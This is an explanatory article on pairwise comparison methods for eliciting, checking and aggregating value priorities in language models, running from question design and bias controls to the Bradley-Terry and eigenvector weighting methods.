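# Pairwise Comparison Methods for Eliciting and Checking Value Priorities in Language Models

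## What it means to compare values in pairs

In pairwise comparison, a researcher shows someone two things at a time, asks which comes first, and uses the answers to work out how that person orders the whole set. Psychologists have used the method to study handwriting and the gravity of crimes, and decision analysts have used it to divide resources. Researchers now use it with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to learn which of two values a model favours when it cannot serve both. A value priority is the precedence or weight that one value has over another in such a conflict.

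Honesty, care and privacy can conflict in a single conversation. Suppose a family shares an AI assistant that can read everyone's messages. The father, who is recovering from an operation, asks it why his daughter has not called all week, because he is afraid she has had an accident. In fact she has lost her job, and she has written to her mother that he must not find out yet. The assistant could tell him about the job, which is honest and would end his fear but breaks the daughter's confidence. It could say that it knows the reason but can't share it, which is honest and protects her privacy but leaves him frightened. Or it could say that her phone is broken, which would reassure him and protect her privacy but is false. Each reply gives up exactly one of the three values, so choosing between two replies also means choosing between two values. Preferring the full answer to the refusal puts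 care above privacy, preferring the refusal to the lie puts honesty above care, and preferring the full answer to the lie puts honesty above privacy.

### Ratings and forced choices

Respondents who rate the importance of each value from 1 to 5 can give every value a 5, which doesn't show which they put first. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes an experiment on this in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national poll of American adults. Some respondents ranked 13 qualities of a child by picking the three most desirable and the three least important, then the most desirable and least important of those. Others rated every quality on a five-point scale. Among the 973 parents, those who used the scale rated all 13 qualities as important on average. For the group as a whole, the two methods still produced similar orders, with honesty first in both and a correlation of 0.966 between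 them.

Ranking and rating gave different results for individual parents. Parents who ranked self-directed qualities such as curiosity high tended to rank obedience and good manners low. Among parents who rated, the two kinds of quality rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.678 between the underlying factors, probably because some people rate everything high. Ranking also creates some opposition by itself, since one quality can only move up if another moves down. Education, income and other background facts explained 44 percent of the variation in parents' leanings when they ranked and 27 percent when they rated. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, drew on the same survey and also found that the two methods agreed on the group's order but differed in underlying structure. However, some earlier work had found that ratings predict slightly better, and Maio,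 Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings are more valid.

Subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings partly corrects this problem. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models shift people's values, cites this as the usual correction and points out that rating every item 5 expresses the same priorities as rating every item 3. The correction removes differences in how generously people rate, but it cannot separate values that a respondent has tied. Someone who gave honesty, care and privacy a 5 each ends up with three zeros and no guidance for the father's question.

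A forced choice does separate them, because the respondent has to give something up. But the respondent must answer even if it has no settled priority. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, reviews evidence that forced formats change models' answers, but the studies disagree on the direction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' choices move closer to random once one corrects for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found fairly stable answers across formats. In one spot check, GPT-4 weighed both sides and chose neither in five of six free-text answers.

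Respondents may also pick whatever sounds more virtuous. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) counters this by pairing statements of similar desirability, so that neither choice is more flattering. To match the statements, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 100 personality statements for desirability. The two models' average scores correlated at 0.993.

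### Plain choices, graded judgments and what they yield

A plain choice between two values records only which one the respondent puts first. A graded judgment also records how much more important that value is, usually on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme dominance). For example, a respondent might judge honesty to be three times as important as care. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) covers an intermediate format, in which the respondent reports a moderate or strong preference without giving a ratio.

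The results can take two forms as well. A ranking gives the order of the values, and weights give their relative importance in numbers. Two respondents with the same ranking can make different choices that only their weights would predict. For example, both might rank honesty first, care second and privacy third, but one has weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the other has 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the story changed so that news of the lost job would upset the father instead of calming him, honesty would favor telling him, while care and privacy would favor keeping quiet. Assuming that the weights can simply be added, the first respondent would still tell him (0.57 against 0.43) and the second would keep quiet (0.40 against 0.60).

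### Transitivity and the value of spare answers

Transitivity is the property that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Someone who puts care above privacy, privacy above honesty and honesty above care violates it. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, state that if a respondent can compare every pair and the comparisons are transitive, each value can be given a number so that the preferred value in any pair always has the higher number. This is impossible with a loop like this one, because care would need a higher number than privacy, privacy a higher one than honesty, and honesty a higher one than care. A practical objection to loops is the "money pump", in which a person with such preferences pays a little for each of a series of exchanges they consider improvements, and finishes where they began with less money.

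If the researcher had asked for a ranking, the loop could not have appeared, because a list has a top and a bottom. The statistician Kendall gave this as a reason to use pairs in *Biometrics* in 1955. He thought loops might arise because a preference often depends on several factors at once, and he wanted a method that would allow loops to appear.

Graded judgments have to meet a stricter standard. In *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, Brunelli (2016) gives the example that if one option is twice as good as a second, and the second is twice as good as a third, the first should be four times as good as the third. In symbols, a<sub>ik</sub> = a<sub>ij</sub> × a<sub>jk</sub>, where a<sub>ij</sub> is the ratio of item i's weight to item j's. If a respondent says honesty counts twice as much as care, and care twice as much as privacy, they should say honesty counts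 four times as much as privacy. An answer of 3 would be slightly inconsistent but wouldn't change the ranking. An answer of one half would make the ranking circular, because it puts privacy above honesty.

The third answer can serve as a check because the first two were already enough to fix the weights. In general, *n* values have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, but *n* − 1 graded judgments fix all the weights, provided they link every value to the rest. Seven values need only six judgments out of a possible 21, which leaves 15 extra. Each of the 21 belongs to five different triples, so it can be checked against the other two judgments in each. Plain choices carry less information, so inconsistencies are harder to detect. Choosing honesty over care and care over privacy implies choosing honesty over privacy. But if honesty is chosen over both care and privacy, either choice between those two is consistent.

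The tools for such checks took half a century to develop. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences and had them underline the more serious one in each. He converted the proportions into distances on a scale. If 90 percent call A worse than B and 55 percent call B worse than C, then A lies much further from B than B does from C. To test the scale, he used it to predict the original proportions. It predicted, for example, that 83 percent would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 percent had. Thurstone's scale described the students as a group, whereas Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, proposed a test that works on one judge's plain choices and counts circular triads, the loops of three. Saaty (1977), in *A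 Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, used graded judgments on the scale from 1 to 9 to derive both a set of weights and an index of how inconsistent the judgments are. Decision analysts call his method the analytic hierarchy process.

### Four questions about a set of answers

A respondent's values can be "consistent" in several senses, and consistency in one sense guarantees little about the others.

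A comparison is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone expected the same observer to judge the same pair differently on different occasions, and he used that variation to build his scale. Some inconsistency is therefore expected between values of similar priority, and researchers can treat it as evidence that the priorities are close.

The term "consistency" is best reserved for whether a respondent's answers fit together, which is separate from whether the respondent repeats them. A respondent might give the same circular preferences among care, privacy and honesty every week for a year. Those answers would be perfectly reliable, but no ranking could fit them. Another respondent might give answers that form a clear ranking each week, but a different ranking every time.

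Validity is the degree to which the answers measure the intended value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an annotator, a person who judges model outputs for training, who reads "helpful" as "informative" when others read it as "emotionally supportive". That annotator can sincerely give the same answers month after month while judging something other than what the researcher meant to ask about. Checks on repetition or fit will not expose this. Saaty warned that improving consistency does not bring the result closer to the "real" solution; it only makes the judgments more logically related than random ones. He considered consistency necessary but not sufficient for a scale to represent a real problem.

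The last question is whether the priority is a good one. A respondent could put privacy above everything, mean it, repeat it and never contradict it, and still be wrong to leave the father in fear. Thurstone set this question aside at the start, noting that his students' view of which crimes were serious might be quite mistaken by an objective standard. Wasson and colleagues also set it aside for language models. They favour no particular order of moral principles and test only whether a model's choices fit some order, which they regard as a precondition for asking whether that order is acceptable. They add that a model could pass the test through a process with no moral content.

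### Why training makes inconsistency matter

Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train language models. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score and learns to score the preferred ones higher. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

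Giving each reply a single score cannot represent preferences that form a loop. Suppose that in the data, the full answer beats the refusal, the refusal beats the white lie, and the white lie beats the full answer, all by the same margin. The best fit gives the three replies equal scores, and small chance differences in wording or sampling can then determine which reply the model learns to give. Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators' inconsistency is systematic in two such datasets, and warn that reward models may learn framing effects, differences of interpretation and random answers instead of values.

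The loop can arise even when each annotator is consistent, as in the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, which LiCalzi recounts. Suppose one annotator ranks the replies, from best to worst, as full answer, refusal, white lie. A second ranks them refusal, white lie, full answer, and a third ranks them white lie, full answer, refusal. Two of the three then prefer the full answer to the refusal, two prefer the refusal to the white lie, and two prefer the white lie to the full answer. Unless the dataset records who gave each answer, an auditor cannot tell this case from one in which all three annotators contradict themselves. Better instructions may help an annotator who is inconsistent, but they will not settle a real disagreement among consistent ones.

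### When there may be no ranking to find

A numerical ranking requires completeness as well as transitivity, which means that the respondent must be able to compare any two options, if only to call them equal. Many philosophers doubt that values always allow this. In a standard argument, someone finds neither the refusal nor the white lie better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a white lie that comforts the father slightly more, should make it the better reply. If the person still cannot choose, the two replies were not equal and may be incomparable. The usual formats do not let respondents say so. A 1 on Saaty's scale means equal importance, and Thurstone told his students to underline one offence in every pair even if they had to guess. Such guesses can easily form a loop, which is then the fault of the question.

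Priorities may also depend on the case. It is reasonable to put care above privacy when the father is frantic and the secret is a lost job, but to reverse that order when he is mildly curious and the secret is a medical diagnosis. These answers contradict each other only if a researcher records both as "care against privacy" and ignores the details of each case. Wasson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They allow that a model may have good reason to reorder its principles as the severity of the violations changes, and leave that judgment to experts in ethics, but they see no such justification when the order changes only because the two options swapped positions.

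How much variation to accept also depends on the use. Wasson and colleagues cite a proposal by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once, which would make a single fixed ranking the wrong requirement. They suggest that for high-stakes work that follows a protocol, one ranking applied consistently may be the right target.

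## Choosing the values and asking the questions

A ranking includes only the values the researcher lists, and it can change with how the questions describe those values and which answers they allow. The researcher makes these choices before calculating the ranking, and statistical methods can correct only some of their effects.

### The list of values

Researchers can take a list of values from an existing theory or extract one from texts. Wasson and colleagues took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgments: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) studied which values language models favour in software development. They reused 12 values, such as privacy and transparency, from a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues so that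 they could compare the models with the 607 members of the US public and 140 AI practitioners in that survey. A ready-made list is short and comes with definitions, but it may not fit the cases being studied. For example, the seven moral foundations include neither honesty nor privacy, so they could not describe the choice about the father.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, built their list of values from 5,728 real dilemmas posted in four Reddit advice forums. They had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in one to four words, which gave 2,288 distinct values. They then grouped these by meaning into 175, then 33, and finally 4: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels and accepted 92 percent. However, GPT-4o was also one of the three models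 they later tested, so its choices were described in terms it had supplied.

A finer list needs far more questions. The 2,288 values form about 2.6 million pairs, while the 33 form 528 and the 4 form 6. But a coarse list hides conflicts between values it groups together. In the women's advice forum, security against stability was the fourth most common conflict among the 33 values, but the four-value list cannot record this conflict because it combines the two values. In a value-ranking exploration on the forum LessWrong, Tim ranked 3,302 values using 43,960 questions from a dataset by Zhang and colleagues. Even if no pair appeared twice, those questions would cover less than 1 percent of the possible pairs, so most of the ranking rests on indirect comparisons.

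Near-duplicate values can distort a ranking even when every answer is sound. Suppose a model chooses privacy over care 70 percent of the time, privacy over honesty 60 percent, and care over honesty 90 percent. Privacy's average win rate is then 65 percent and care's is 60. If the researcher adds "truthfulness" and the model treats it exactly like honesty, care moves into first place because each value's result against honesty now counts twice, which raises care's average to 70 percent and lowers privacy's to about 63. The model would also mostly be guessing if forced to choose between honesty and truthfulness.

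Chen and colleagues merged groups with identical or very similar names, and Tim had a language model merge similar labels, which cut the number of values from 3,302 to 2,940. Researchers can also swap in synonyms to see whether the names matter. When Yamani and colleagues asked models to pick the five most important values, they tried replacing "fairness" with "justice" or "non-discrimination", for example. The top five stayed the same for seven of eight models. Those eight were the most stable of the 23 models they had screened, so a typical model's choices might change more.

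### Words, sentences and dilemmas

Bare value words keep irrelevant detail out of the question, but the respondent has to imagine the situation. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models abstract pairs from a list of 16 values and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two options made up 48 to 100 percent of the answers, depending on the model. Yamani and colleagues gave their models slightly more detail by naming a setting, such as medicine or banking, and stating which value would be reduced, as in "ensuring privacy while reducing fairness".

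Describing a violation of each value in one sentence makes the conflict concrete. Wasson and colleagues asked which of two acts is morally worse, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats (physical care) or the US ambassador mocking Americans while in Great Britain (loyalty). But the examples may represent only part of the value. The victim is an animal in five of the six physical-care sentences, so a model that puts physical care first may mainly be reacting to animal cruelty.

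Full dilemmas come closest to real use, and *LitmusValues* (Chiu et al., 2026) uses them to look for risky behaviour. But these dilemmas also involve values that the researcher did not intend to test. In Tim's example, a user who claims to be helping the police with a child-abuse case asks how to recover deleted files. The question is meant to set legal justice against experience sharing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give specifics because such work needs legal authority and expertise, and its reply scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Those scores favour legal justice, but the reply was probably due to caution about misuse.

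An option can also serve several values at once. Chen and colleagues assign one value to each option and acknowledge that this is a simplification. The refusal in the father's case serves both honesty and privacy, so crediting it to privacy alone would overstate the priority given to privacy.

A question's wording can also favour one value, as the police story favours legal justice. Tim accounted for this by adding a bias term to a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each value a single strength. The term raises the predicted chance that the favoured value wins, so a win counts as weaker evidence when the wording favoured the winner than when it favoured the other value. A single term can correct for the average effect of wording, but not for questions whose wording is unusually slanted. The fitted strengths predicted 62 percent of held-out comparisons for o4-mini and 88 percent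 for Grok-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a single ranking describes some models much better than others.

In dilemmas collected from real life, some values also meet far more often than others. Chen and colleagues therefore computed a win rate for each pair separately:

R<sub>ij</sub> = (times the model prefers value i to value j) / (dilemmas in which i and j both occur)

They then averaged each value's win rates against the other three values. Suppose care wins 40 percent of 900 dilemmas against growth and 80 percent of 100 against security. Pooling all 1,000 gives care a win rate of 44 percent, mainly because most of them are against growth, while averaging the two rates gives 60 percent. The average treats all opponents equally, but it gives the 100 dilemmas as much weight as the 900, so a rare pair can add a lot of noise. Benevolence & Connection had the lowest average for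 all three models.

Some values do not show up in comparisons of individual decisions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of wanting an automated rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whether one decision fits that aim depends on all the other decisions, so a researcher who wants to study this kind of fairness needs to ask about whole sets of decisions.

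### Severity and the number of scenarios

If a model picks the cat traps as worse than the ambassador's joke, the choice may reflect a priority of physical care over loyalty, or just a difference in how serious the two acts are. Human raters scored the traps 3.6 and the joke 2.8 on a five-point scale of wrongness. Wasson and colleagues sorted their sentences into six blocks of decreasing severity, but in every block raters scored the physical-care violation 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the loyalty violation. They warn that their rankings of the principles may partly reflect severity. Their test of whether the choices fit any ranking at all does not have this problem.

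With only one scenario per pair, a researcher cannot tell whether a model's choice reflects the value or the details of the story. Several scenarios help if those details vary, but not if the same value has the more serious violation in all of them. A better design would match the violations in severity, or make each value's violation the more serious one in some scenarios. For example, the ambassador's joke (2.8) could be paired with the mildest physical-care sentence, in which a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler (2.7). If a model still chose the ruler sentence as worse, severity would be a less likely explanation. However, only about 30 people rated each sentence, and nobody has shown that the models' ratings would match theirs.

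Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, deliberately varied intensity. They wrote "ladders", sets of seven versions of a statement in which one property grows stronger step by step. With a ladder of privacy violations, for example, a researcher could find out how serious a violation has to be before it outweighs a particular lie. Changing only one property at a time was hard. Human reviewers sent back 35 ladders, some because several value-relevant properties changed at once, and further checks by a language model reduced 146 ladders to 100.

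### What the respondent may answer

The usual format is a forced choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show a model two states of the world, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to reply only "A" or "B". This nearly always gives a usable answer, but the answer doesn't show whether the model has a firm preference or is guessing.

Flanigan and Si write that respondents may guess because of conflict or indifference. Someone who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or 1,000 strangers may be conflicted because they have strong reasons on both sides. A choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag produces indifference, since there is no reason to choose either. A single "tie" option merges the two states, so it is better to offer "equally important" and "I cannot decide" separately. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting respondents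 report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when one option covered both states.

Models seldom give a neutral answer unless the prompt offers one. Wasson and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave words such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability of at most 0.074 percent when the prompt asked for one of two numbers. In *Mind the Gap*, which offered neutral answers, they made up about half or more of all answers. The models and questions differ, but the large gap suggests that the format largely determines how much indecision a researcher sees. What the model is comparing also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared the quality of 7,000 pairs of responses with the option to call a tie, and did so for only 3.9 percent of them. When it scored the same responses separately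 from 0 to 100, 59.8 percent of the pairs tied.

Researchers then have to decide how to handle undecided answers. Yamani and colleagues asked each question 50 times. For fairness versus privacy, more than half the answers from the Gemini Flash models and Phi-4 expressed no clear preference. They report this in the text but leave undecided answers out of the charts.

Mahajan and colleagues also dropped neutral answers, so their rankings use only the comparisons in which a model chose one value over the other. For Llama 3.1 405B, this raised the correlation between its ranking of value words and its forced choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below, because few non-neutral answers remained. Any ranking should therefore be reported with the share of neutral answers for each pair.

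On a scale from 1 to 9, a grade of 1 means that two values are equally important. Asking about each pair in both orders also provides a consistency check, because the answers should be reciprocals. If honesty is three times as important as care, care should be one third as important as honesty. If a model answers 4 in one order and 1 in the other, the two can be combined with a geometric mean, which gives 2. However, a grade of 3 may not correspond to a threefold difference in importance in the model's other choices.

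Models may answer more consistently on a scale than with yes or no. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had models rate the two courses of action in moral dilemmas separately, under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The resulting preferences typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a range from −1 to 1, while biases in yes-no answers reached 0.9. Because the models rated each action separately, the result may not apply to judgments of how many times more important one value is than another.

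Researchers can also measure the strength of a preference from the model's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Wasson and colleagues labelled the options "1" and "2" and read the probabilities of those two tokens, so one query could distinguish a 51 percent preference from a 99 percent one. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide these probabilities, and could not use the method when a model reasoned before answering. They also note that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption, and other researchers have found that the option favoured by the first-token probabilities can differ from the answer the model goes on to write.

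The alternative is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. If a model is evenly divided between two options, the measured percentage has a standard error of about 16 points with ten answers and about 7 with 50. Repeats are informative only if the answers can vary, so they add little at a temperature of 0, where the model picks its most probable token.

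Letting the model reason before it answers can change the result substantially. Ajayi and colleagues compared each ladder of increasingly attractive statements with fixed alternatives. They measured the share of cases in which the model's chance of choosing the ladder's statement never fell as the statement became more attractive. With reasoning, this share rose from 25 to 58 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54 to 74 percent for Mini and from 41 to 59 percent for the standard model. Researchers should use the same reasoning setting that people will use with the model, or report results with and without reasoning.

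Models can also answer in their own words. Huang had a second model classify each such answer as favoring one course of action, favoring the other, or not clearly committing to either. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers, and the results correlated well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). This method avoids fixed options, but a second model has to classify every answer.

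### Both orders, flips and refusals

If honesty always appears first, a habit of picking the first option looks like a preference for honesty. Researchers call this position bias, and they can separate it from the preference by asking each pair in both orders. Let p<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model chooses honesty when it is listed first, and p<sub>−</sub> the probability when it is listed second. Huang computes

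z = p<sub>+</sub> + p<sub>−</sub> − 1 and b = p<sub>+</sub> − p<sub>−</sub>

where z measures the preference and b the pull of the position. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.4 for both. A model that always picks the first option has z = 0 and b = 1, while one that chooses at random has 0 for both. An average over the two orders would make these two models look identical, so it is worth reporting b as well.

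Order bias can vary between studies, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests a model called JEV on replications of political science studies, reports a lean of 3.6 percentage points toward the second option in one study and almost no average lean in another. Reversing the order changed the winner in nearly 9 percent of pairs in both studies. The average lean can be small despite these changes because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4 percent of the time, about one-sixth as often. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, about 7.5 percent of choices changed with the order. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but flips that cluster in a few pairs of values could still affect the results for those pairs.

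Researchers disagree about whether models favour a position or a label such as "A". If "A" always comes first, swapping the two texts cancels both effects. *GYROval* reports that telling a model that the order is random does not remove the bias. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a broader precaution that combines random orders, random option names and four versions of the instructions. The position of a neutral option has to vary too. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), changing only the positions of the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8 percent of questions.

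Swapping the order does not reveal every bias. Huang found that GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased when "do you approve?" was changed to "do you oppose?", but a fuller design with neutral labels revealed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whatever the question was. Asking which of two acts is worse avoids yes-no answers. For some pairs, also asking which act is more acceptable would show whether the direction of the question matters.

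Mazeika and colleagues interpret a flip, where the winner changes with the order of the options, as indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Counting flips as 50-50 also improved predictions of other choices for a wide range of models. However, a pull toward "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would change the answer only when the preference is weak. Averaging the two orders makes sense under either explanation, but the example does not show that the model uses "A" to express indifference.

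Another option is to include the order of the options in the statistical model. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this for choices between ways of running an emergency department, and compares the resulting predictions with those based on order alone. If order alone predicted the answers equally well, there would be little preference left to measure. Wasson and colleagues instead analyse the two orders separately and treat disagreement between them as a fault. This is the strictest approach, and it suits a study of whether a model's choices are reliable.

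Refusals need a separate category. Counting them as ties assumes that the model ranks the options equally, and dropping them assumes that the refused questions resemble the answered ones. Huang recorded refusals separately and analysed two dilemmas about veterinary care on their own because some companies' models refused to answer them.

### The AI Values Dashboard as a worked protocol

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries rather than ethical values, so readers can't tell from a high rank which value produced it. The researchers ask the model about every pair once in each order, with extended thinking disabled. The model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B. The researchers drop refusals and unreadable replies, then compute one score per item from its wins in the remaining replies.

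Asking each question with the options in both orders cancels a steady position bias in the scores. But with only one answer per order, random variation can look like position bias. If a model chooses the same person 80 percent of the time in either order, its two answers will still disagree in 32 percent of cases. A model with no preference at all will name the same winner twice half the time. These errors largely even out in a ranking based on thousands of pairs, but the result for any single pair is weak evidence.

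Answering with thinking disabled takes less compute, but it could miss preferences that change with longer reasoning. Asking for a brief reason also means the pick is not quite an immediate reaction. Dropping refusals could exclude the most sensitive comparisons. If a model declines most questions about a controversial politician, the politician's rank will depend on the few it answered. The published files mark both flips and refusals as "tie", so readers cannot tell from a tie whether the model was inconsistent or declined to answer.

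The wording of the question also matters. To compare how a model values different people, the Center for AI Safety asks it four questions: whom it would work for, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts to do the right thing and whom it cares about more. Someone could reasonably trust one person more and care more about another, so the separate ranks published for each question are more informative than a single combined rank.

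### A budget for the questions

Seven values form 21 pairs, so six scenarios per pair, each shown in both option orders, make 252 questions. Wasson and colleagues used this design and needed only one replicate (one answer to each question) because they read probabilities directly. A researcher who samples ten answers per question needs 2,520 answers, or 5,040 to run the questions both with and without reasoning. Adding a neutral option and showing the three options in all six orders takes 756 questions per replicate. With 16 values, the original two-option design would take 1,440 questions per replicate.

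Adding scenarios is usually a better use of the budget than adding replicates. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based the error estimates on at most 18 dilemmas, because repeating the same dilemma reveals little about new ones. Going from six to twelve scenarios per pair adds 252 questions, the same number as a second replicate, but also tests whether the priority holds in different cases.

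## Turning comparisons into priorities

Graded judgments and plain choices need different calculations. For graded judgments, the calculation finds the weights that best match the stated ratios. Plain choices don't include ratios, so any measure of distance between values has to come from how often each one wins.

### Weights from graded judgments

Suppose a respondent judges honesty to be 3 times as important as care, care 3 times as important as privacy, and honesty 5 times as important as privacy. A comparison matrix is a table of these judgments, where each entry is the importance of the row value relative to the column value.

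| | Honesty | Care | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Care** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Privacy** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The matrix is reciprocal, meaning each entry is 1 divided by its mirror image across the diagonal. If the judgments were consistent, honesty would be 9 times as important as privacy, and dividing any column by its total would give the same weights. Here the first column gives 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, and the last gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, so the researcher needs a compromise between them.

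The geometric mean method multiplies the *n* entries in each row, takes the *n*th root, and divides each root by their total so that the weights sum to 1. Honesty's row gives the cube root of 15, or 2.47. Care's gives 1 and privacy's gives 0.41. Dividing by their total of 3.87 gives weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. These weights imply ratios of 2.5, 2.5 and 6.1 in place of the stated 3, 3 and 5, so each differs from the stated ratio by the same factor, about 1.22. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) explains that the method finds the consistent matrix closest to the judgments, measured by squared differences between logarithms. On that scale, a judgment that is double what it should be is as large an error as one that is half what it should be.

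Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector, the set of weights *w* that satisfies

A*w* = λ<sub>max</sub>*w*

where A is the matrix and λ<sub>max</sub> is its largest eigenvalue. To find it, start with equal weights. Give each value a new score by multiplying each entry in its row by the weight of the column value and adding the results, then rescale the scores to sum to 1. After two rounds the example already gives 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, and further rounds barely change them. With consistent judgments, every product in a value's row equals that value's weight, so λ<sub>max</sub> equals *n*. Here it is 3.04, and the excess over 3 is the basis of Saaty's consistency ratio.

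The eigenvector and geometric mean methods always agree for three values, but can differ for four or more. Saaty argued for the eigenvector because it gives the right weights when judgments are consistent, and small changes in the judgments change the weights only slightly. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, replied that many other formulas also have these properties, including adding up each row or reading off one column. They preferred the geometric mean because it is easier to compute and follows from a standard statistical model of errors.

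The eigenvector can also give a different ranking if the researcher asks how much less important one item is than another, instead of how much more. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give a matrix of five items in which the second item gets the most weight, 39 percent against 37 for the first. If the researcher enters the same judgments as answers to the reversed question, the first item leads by 41 percent to 36. This matrix passes Saaty's usual consistency test. The geometric mean ranks the first item highest either way, because reversing the question inverts every row's result.

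Bozóki and Csató describe four other weaknesses of the eigenvector that the geometric mean avoids. One is that changing a judgment in an item's favour can lower that item's rank, though simulations found this only in very inconsistent matrices. They add that nobody knows how often such problems matter in practice. In simulations, Csató (*Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, 2022) found that the geometric mean falls almost midway between the eigenvector results for the two forms of the question. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) notes that researchers still do not all agree on the best method, although many studies favour the geometric mean. The geometric mean is a sensible default. Computing the eigenvector as well takes little effort and shows whether the ranking depends on the formula.

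### Win counts and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest way to rank values from plain choices is to count wins, which works well if the researcher has asked about every pair equally often. Counting is safer than entering each win into a comparison matrix as an arbitrary number, such as 3 or 5, and taking the eigenvector. Bozóki and Csató show this with a chess tournament in which the weakest of six players won only one game, but against one of the two strongest. The eigenvector ranks this player last if a win is entered as less than about 3.5, but ahead of three players with two wins each if the number is higher. The geometric mean ranks the players by their number of wins, whatever number a win is given.

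Win counts are misleading when some values face weaker opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by estimating all the strengths together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If value *i* has strength θ<sub>i</sub>, the probability that the respondent chooses it over *j* is

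P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

Two values with equal strengths each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. A difference of 1 gives the stronger value a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent. A maximum-likelihood fit finds the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. With those strengths, each value's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair is compared the same number of times, ranking the values by strength gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

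The model assumes that one number can describe each value's strength, and that the answers are independent once the strengths are known. It also needs every value to have some wins and some losses. If a language model chooses honesty every time, as can easily happen at a temperature of 0, the best-fitting strength for honesty is infinite. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) avoids this by adding a small penalty for large strengths, and counts each tie as half a win for each side. Counting ties this way pulls the two strengths together whatever the reason for the tie. Flanigan and Si point out that the standard model reduces all the evidence to one difference in score, so it cannot distinguish conflict from indifference.

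### Thurstone's model

Thurstone's model assumes that the strength of each item varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal curve, and that the respondent chooses whichever is stronger at the time. If *i* and *j* have average strengths μ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> and variances σ<sub>i</sub>² and σ<sub>j</sub>², then

P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>) / √(σ<sub>i</sub>² + σ<sub>j</sub>²))

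where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the variances are equal, the results are usually close to those of Bradley-Terry, which is easier to compute and allows for somewhat more upsets.

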